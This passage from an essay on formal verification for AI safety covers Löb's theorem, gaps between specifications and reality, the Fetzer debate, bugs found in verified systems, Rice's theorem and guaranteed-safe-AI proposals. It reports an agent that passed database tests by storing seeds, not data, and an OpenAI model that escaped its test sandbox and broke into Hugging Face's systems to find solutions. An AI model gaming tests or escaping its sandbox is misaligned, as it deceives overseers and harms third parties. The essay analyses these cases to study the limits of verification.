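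To approve the successor, the old program has to show that these proofs can be trusted. For every action b that the successor might take, it needs to prove

□(b achieves the goal) → (b achieves the goal).

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that action b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal" only if T can already prove that b achieves the goal. So the old program can't trust an action just because its successor has proved that it works. It would have to prove in advance that each possible action works, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

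The old program can still check the successor's proofs one at a time. When the successor supplies a proof object for a particular plan, the old program can accept the conclusion if the proof checks, as an operating system does with proof-carrying code. Löb's theorem only prevents the old program from approving all of the successor's proofs in advance. But checking each proof requires the old program to keep running.

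Another solution is to give the successor a weaker system. If the old program uses T plus the axiom that T is sound, it can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can approve only a program that uses a system weaker than T. If the first program has n such axioms stacked on top of T, none of them are left after n replacements.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered the problem only partly solved. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of "if P is provable, then P" in the proof assistant HOL4. They assumed that a very large infinite set exists, which let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 and show that statements mean the same inside the model as outside. With an infinite hierarchy of such sets, they could prove results for many models at once, a technique meant for verifying systems that replace themselves.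 HOL4 can't prove that these sets exist, so anyone who uses the method has to accept their existence as an additional axiom.

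## What does a correct proof leave unproved about behaviour in the world?

A plan can go wrong in four ways even if the kernel is sound, the compiler works, and Lean has accepted a proof that the plan meets its specification. The specification may omit something people wanted, the domain model may be false, the sensors may report the wrong state, or the execution may depart from the plan.

How serious these problems are depends on what the proof is about. A proof might show that an agent follows a permission rule, such as deleting a file only if the file's owner has approved, or that a delivery robot causes no harm to people.

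| Source of the failure | Permission rule | No harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agent overwrites a file with zeros, which doesn't count as deleting it | The specification covers collisions, but the robot blocks a fire exit |
| Domain model | The agent moves a file to a folder that another program empties every night | The floor is wet, so the robot needs twice the expected distance to stop |
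| Sensing | The approvals database lists the wrong owner | The camera misses a child behind a glass door |
| Execution | After a network error, the system repeats a deletion and removes a newer file with the same name | A wheel sticks and the robot swerves into a crowd |

### A database that did not keep its data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents wrote each store for a specific workload and improved it against a set of tests. One version passed the tests and was about six times faster than before. The benchmark generated its values by a fixed rule, so this version kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value when it was requested.

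The case became better known through a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells it as an agent that had "stopped storing data". The original experiment used tests, not proofs, but a proof could also have failed to prevent this.

An obvious specification is that reading a key returns the value just written to it. For every key k, value v and database d,

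get(k, put(k, v, d)) = v.

The version with seeds can't satisfy this for arbitrary values. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds but 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values of 1,000 bytes, so most values have no seed that reproduces them. However, a database that remembers only the latest write does satisfy the equation, although it loses everything else. To exclude it, the specification also needs

get(j, put(k, v, d)) = get(j, d) if j ≠ k.

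Neither equation covers what happens in a power cut or how long a read takes. Both depend on which values v can take. If the model of the environment contains only values that follow the benchmark's rule, the version with seeds can satisfy both equations, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which Stoica co-wrote, uses this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, since nobody had written that the store must preserve arbitrary data. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one, where users store data that no rule can regenerate. A proof shows only that the program meets the written requirements in the assumed environment, so it closes neither gap.

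Both gaps can close for a narrow enough claim. The paper's example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must output (x + y) mod 256, so 200 and 100 must give 44. The circuit has 65,536 possible inputs, and the formula is exactly what people want from it. But a proof that the circuit meets the formula settles only the arithmetic. Its speed, power use and heat tolerance each need a further requirement and a larger model.

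The paper argues that nobody can certify that the model gap is closed in an open environment. Whether the model includes everything relevant depends on what lies outside it, so reasoning within the model can't settle the question. Adding detail only raises the same question about the larger model. This is right, but some models are still less doubtful than others. A permission rule depends mostly on other software, whose behaviour engineers can often define exactly, while a robot's safety depends on floors, weather and people.

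Models of software can be wrong too, as two incidents in July 2026 showed. An OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's solutions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had reached real systems through a misconfigured environment. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A proof that these agents could affect only the sandbox would have relied on the false assumption that the sandbox was isolated.

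More review of the same documents is not enough to find such errors, because the reviewers work from the same requirements and model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends gathering evidence from outside, such as by releasing software to a few users first and writing a monitor for each important assumption. For the sandbox, a monitor could raise an alarm at any connection to an outside address. The alarm would show that the proof no longer applies, even if the agent had not yet done any damage.

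Better specifications do help. In *GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) had AI agents write database engines with proofs. An ordinary program outside the agents' control generated the theorems to prove. These required storage code to preserve all the input data, so the seed trick would fail. But code the agents had tuned to one database could become very slow on others. This happened in 79% of runs on databases the agents had designed to expose weaknesses, and in 24% of runs on databases the researchers had created separately. The theorems covered correct answers and guaranteed that every query would finish, but they set no time limit. Lao and Trummer therefore had the agents look for slow cases and revise the code and its proofs.

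### Fetzer's argument

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that deductive reasoning from a program's text can, in principle, establish all the consequences of running it. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this view in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that verification depends on confusing algorithms with programs. In his view, people can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and people can learn how such a system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

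The article caused an uproar. William Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* lists 14 letters that the journal printed in 1989, one of them signed by ten people. Some readers accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject, and others attacked the editor for publishing the article.

Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reviews the more thoughtful replies. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that verification is a physical science that aims to predict accurately what programs will do. A real logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the difference hardly matters. If this difference made proofs about computers worthless, they wrote, physics would be impossible too. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued that proponents of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons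 why a program works with people's reasons for believing that it will. They held that a proof provides evidence by ruling out certain kinds of error.

Barwise thought such replies conceded too much by no longer treating verification as mathematics. Verification is applied mathematics, and its theorems are about a model of the computer. They apply to the real computer to the extent that the model fits. Usually nobody can prove that a model fits, but there can be good evidence that it does, and Barwise considered models of computers better than most. He called the mistake of confusing the model with the machine the Fallacy of Identification, and found it in much of the verification literature.

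Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short counterexample to the claim that no program can ever be verified. If the specification is a logical truth, every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This doesn't refute the more interesting claim about useful specifications, since a logical truth places no restriction on what the program does.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) returns to the dispute 36 years after co-signing one of the letters. Paulson says Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Testing can't replace proof either, because software can work in almost every case and fail completely in one, whereas someone who has driven a car for a short while can predict fairly well how it will handle a hill.

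Fetzer was right that no theorem by itself guarantees what a physical machine will do. His opponents mostly accepted this, but argued about whether anyone had promised otherwise and how much it mattered. This gap matters little for the permission rule, because the physical assumption is that memory and processors work as designed, and engineers can measure how often they fail. *Program and Code* adds that the steps from a program's text to its execution, such as compiling and loading, are fully automatic, which is not true of mathematical models of physical objects in general. The assumptions for the delivery robot also cover brakes, floors and the people nearby, so Barwise's good opinion of computer models is much less reassuring there.

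### Where people found bugs in verified systems

If Fetzer's critics are right that proofs exclude real errors, bugs in verified systems should be mostly outside the verified parts. Two well-known studies support this prediction.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If two compiled versions of a program give different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. According to Lao and Trummer, the researchers reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Csmith found no case of wrong code in the verified passes of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

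The unverified parts of CompCert did contain errors. The first ones found to produce wrong code were in the front end, whose translation of C into the first verified language had not yet been proved correct. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to cover some of that translation. Another error was in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the model had no such limit, so CompCert could generate instructions that don't exist, which the assembler rejected. The proof about those instructions was correct, but it relied on a model that differed from the real processor.

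GCC and LLVM are far larger than CompCert and perform many more optimisations, so they have more places for bugs, and the totals therefore don't measure how much safer verification makes a compiler. The comparison within CompCert is more informative, because the same testers used the same tool on its verified and unverified code.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs:

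| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the real system used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates, which could make its copies of the data inconsistent. The connecting code has the same role as the action handler in Hill and colleagues' theorem, which must make exactly the changes that the model lists. In a tool-using agent, this code turns an approved call into a request to a real service.

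Sixteen bugs in three prototypes can't establish a general rate. Still, it is striking that none of them were in the verified protocols, since protocol bugs are common even in mature distributed systems without proofs.

Developers of verified software still test it. Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, told Paulson that the team tests code that the proof assumes to be correct and versions of the kernel that have no proof. They also test verified code to measure its speed and to confirm that its interface behaves as people expect.

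### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different objection is that verification is mathematically impossible. It is based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The permission rule shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program might delete a file without approval. Take any program Q and write a new program:

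```
run Q in a simulation that cannot touch any real files
then delete a file without approval
```

The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q halts. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

This rules out a checker that covers every program, always returns yes or no, and is never wrong. A checker can exist if it drops one of these requirements. It can return "unknown", as many neural network verifiers do, accept only programs that come with a proof, as in proof-carrying code, or handle only systems simple enough to analyse completely, such as small neural networks.

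Programmers can also build a program so that a property is easy to prove. They can route every deletion through a small monitor:

```
if the owner has approved, delete the file
otherwise, refuse
```

If Q has no other way to delete files, the combined program satisfies the rule whatever Q does, just as a shield keeps a car safe whatever actions its neural network proposes.

Larger programs can also be proved correct. According to Lao and Trummer, verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years. Rice's theorem did not prevent this because the developers had to prove only their own kernel correct.

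Gabriel Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it satisfies a function describing what people want. They propose instead building systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that these systems always halt.

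"Causes no harm to people" is hard to prove because harm has no exact definition. Even an exact definition would concern what happens to people after the program produces its outputs, so a proof would need a model of those people. Rice's theorem has little to do with this difficulty, since it is about properties with an exact definition.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover such effects. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three components:

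- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A classical planning problem has the same components in miniature, with the domain model as the world model and the goal as the specification. In the larger proposal, the guarantee can be a probability, for example that

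Pr(harm | world model) ≤ ε.

This bound depends on the model being right. Suppose someone proves that a robot has at most a one-in-a-million chance of injuring anyone this year, and there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong. If nothing is known about what happens in that case, the chance of an injury could be as high as

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or just over 1%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change the total, but better evidence for the model would.

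In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that a sufficiently capable system might fool human reviewers or pass any test, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. They therefore want computers that run code only if it comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI would find the proofs, and small programs would check them. Since nobody can easily prove much about a large neural network, they suggest using AI to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that people can verify.

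Finding proofs looks much more realistic than it did in 2023, because language models now prove most of the theorems in several software benchmarks. The claim that what is proved will hold in the world is weaker. A proof rules out violations only within a formal model, so a capable system working against the rules has a reason to look for places where that model is wrong. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox did not have to defeat any proof to get out.

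### Can the world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that proofs work for software as a symbolic object, but argues that they won't provide strong guarantees about the most important physical threats from AI. Proofs about the physical world rest on approximations, which become less accurate over time. For many threats, the necessary models and data don't exist. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what its products do inside many different human bodies. Dickson doubts that AI progress will produce such models soon.

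Dickson also objects that a guarantee about a robot is harder for its recipient to check than one about code. With proof-carrying code, the recipient has the code and can compare it with the proof. Someone who receives a robot with a proof has to determine whether the robot matches the one in the proof, and whether it still will after a year of wear or tampering. This requires repeated inspections. Hardware that erases its secret keys when opened could detect some tampering, but not worn brakes.

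*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, stresses that the guarantees are relative to a world model and are not claims of absolute safety. Engineers in other fields already rely on imperfect models and allow a margin for error. The world model doesn't have to be a complete simulation, because a model for one application can leave out most details as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, if a robot's brakes normally stop it within one metre, the model can assume it needs two.

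These replies work well for bounded tasks. Dickson's worry about missing data is a small problem for the permission rule, because a program can read the exact list of files and approvals. The model needs to cover only the ways software can change a file. Someone still has to decide whether overwriting counts as deletion and confirm that no route bypasses the monitor, but competent engineers can do both. Even Tegmark and Omohundro's demand for a proof before the code runs is practical here.

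The robot is a harder case. Engineers could prove that it never hits anyone while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second, assuming that people walk no faster than 2 metres per second and that the sensors detect everyone within ten metres. Such a proof is plausible with a conservative model and would be useful, but it wouldn't establish that the robot causes no harm. A slow robot can still trip someone, block an ambulance or deliver the wrong medicine. Adding each of these harms to the specification requires a larger world model, and for the last one the model must include human bodies, where Dickson's objection is strongest.

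For an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would also have to predict how they respond, and nobody has a cautious bound on their responses comparable to a bound on walking speed. Ammann's defence therefore supports guarantees for particular systems with well-understood effects. It doesn't show that proofs alone could make any powerful AI safe, but the 2024 proposal can be useful even if they can't.

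### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme as its director, and Ammann joined as a technical specialist, so two of the proposal's main defenders also had a professional stake in it. The original plan had three parts. The first would develop languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would train AI to help write the models and proofs. The third would test the results in applications such as managing electricity grids.

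In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of the programme, because commercial AI models were improving so quickly that they could do much of the work. It shifted the programme's emphasis to the modelling and verification tools. That makes sense if finding proofs is no longer the main difficulty, but the tools still have to help people check whether a model matches the real system. An electricity grid is a good place to try this, since its operators already have tested equations for power flow and continuous measurements to compare with the model's predictions.
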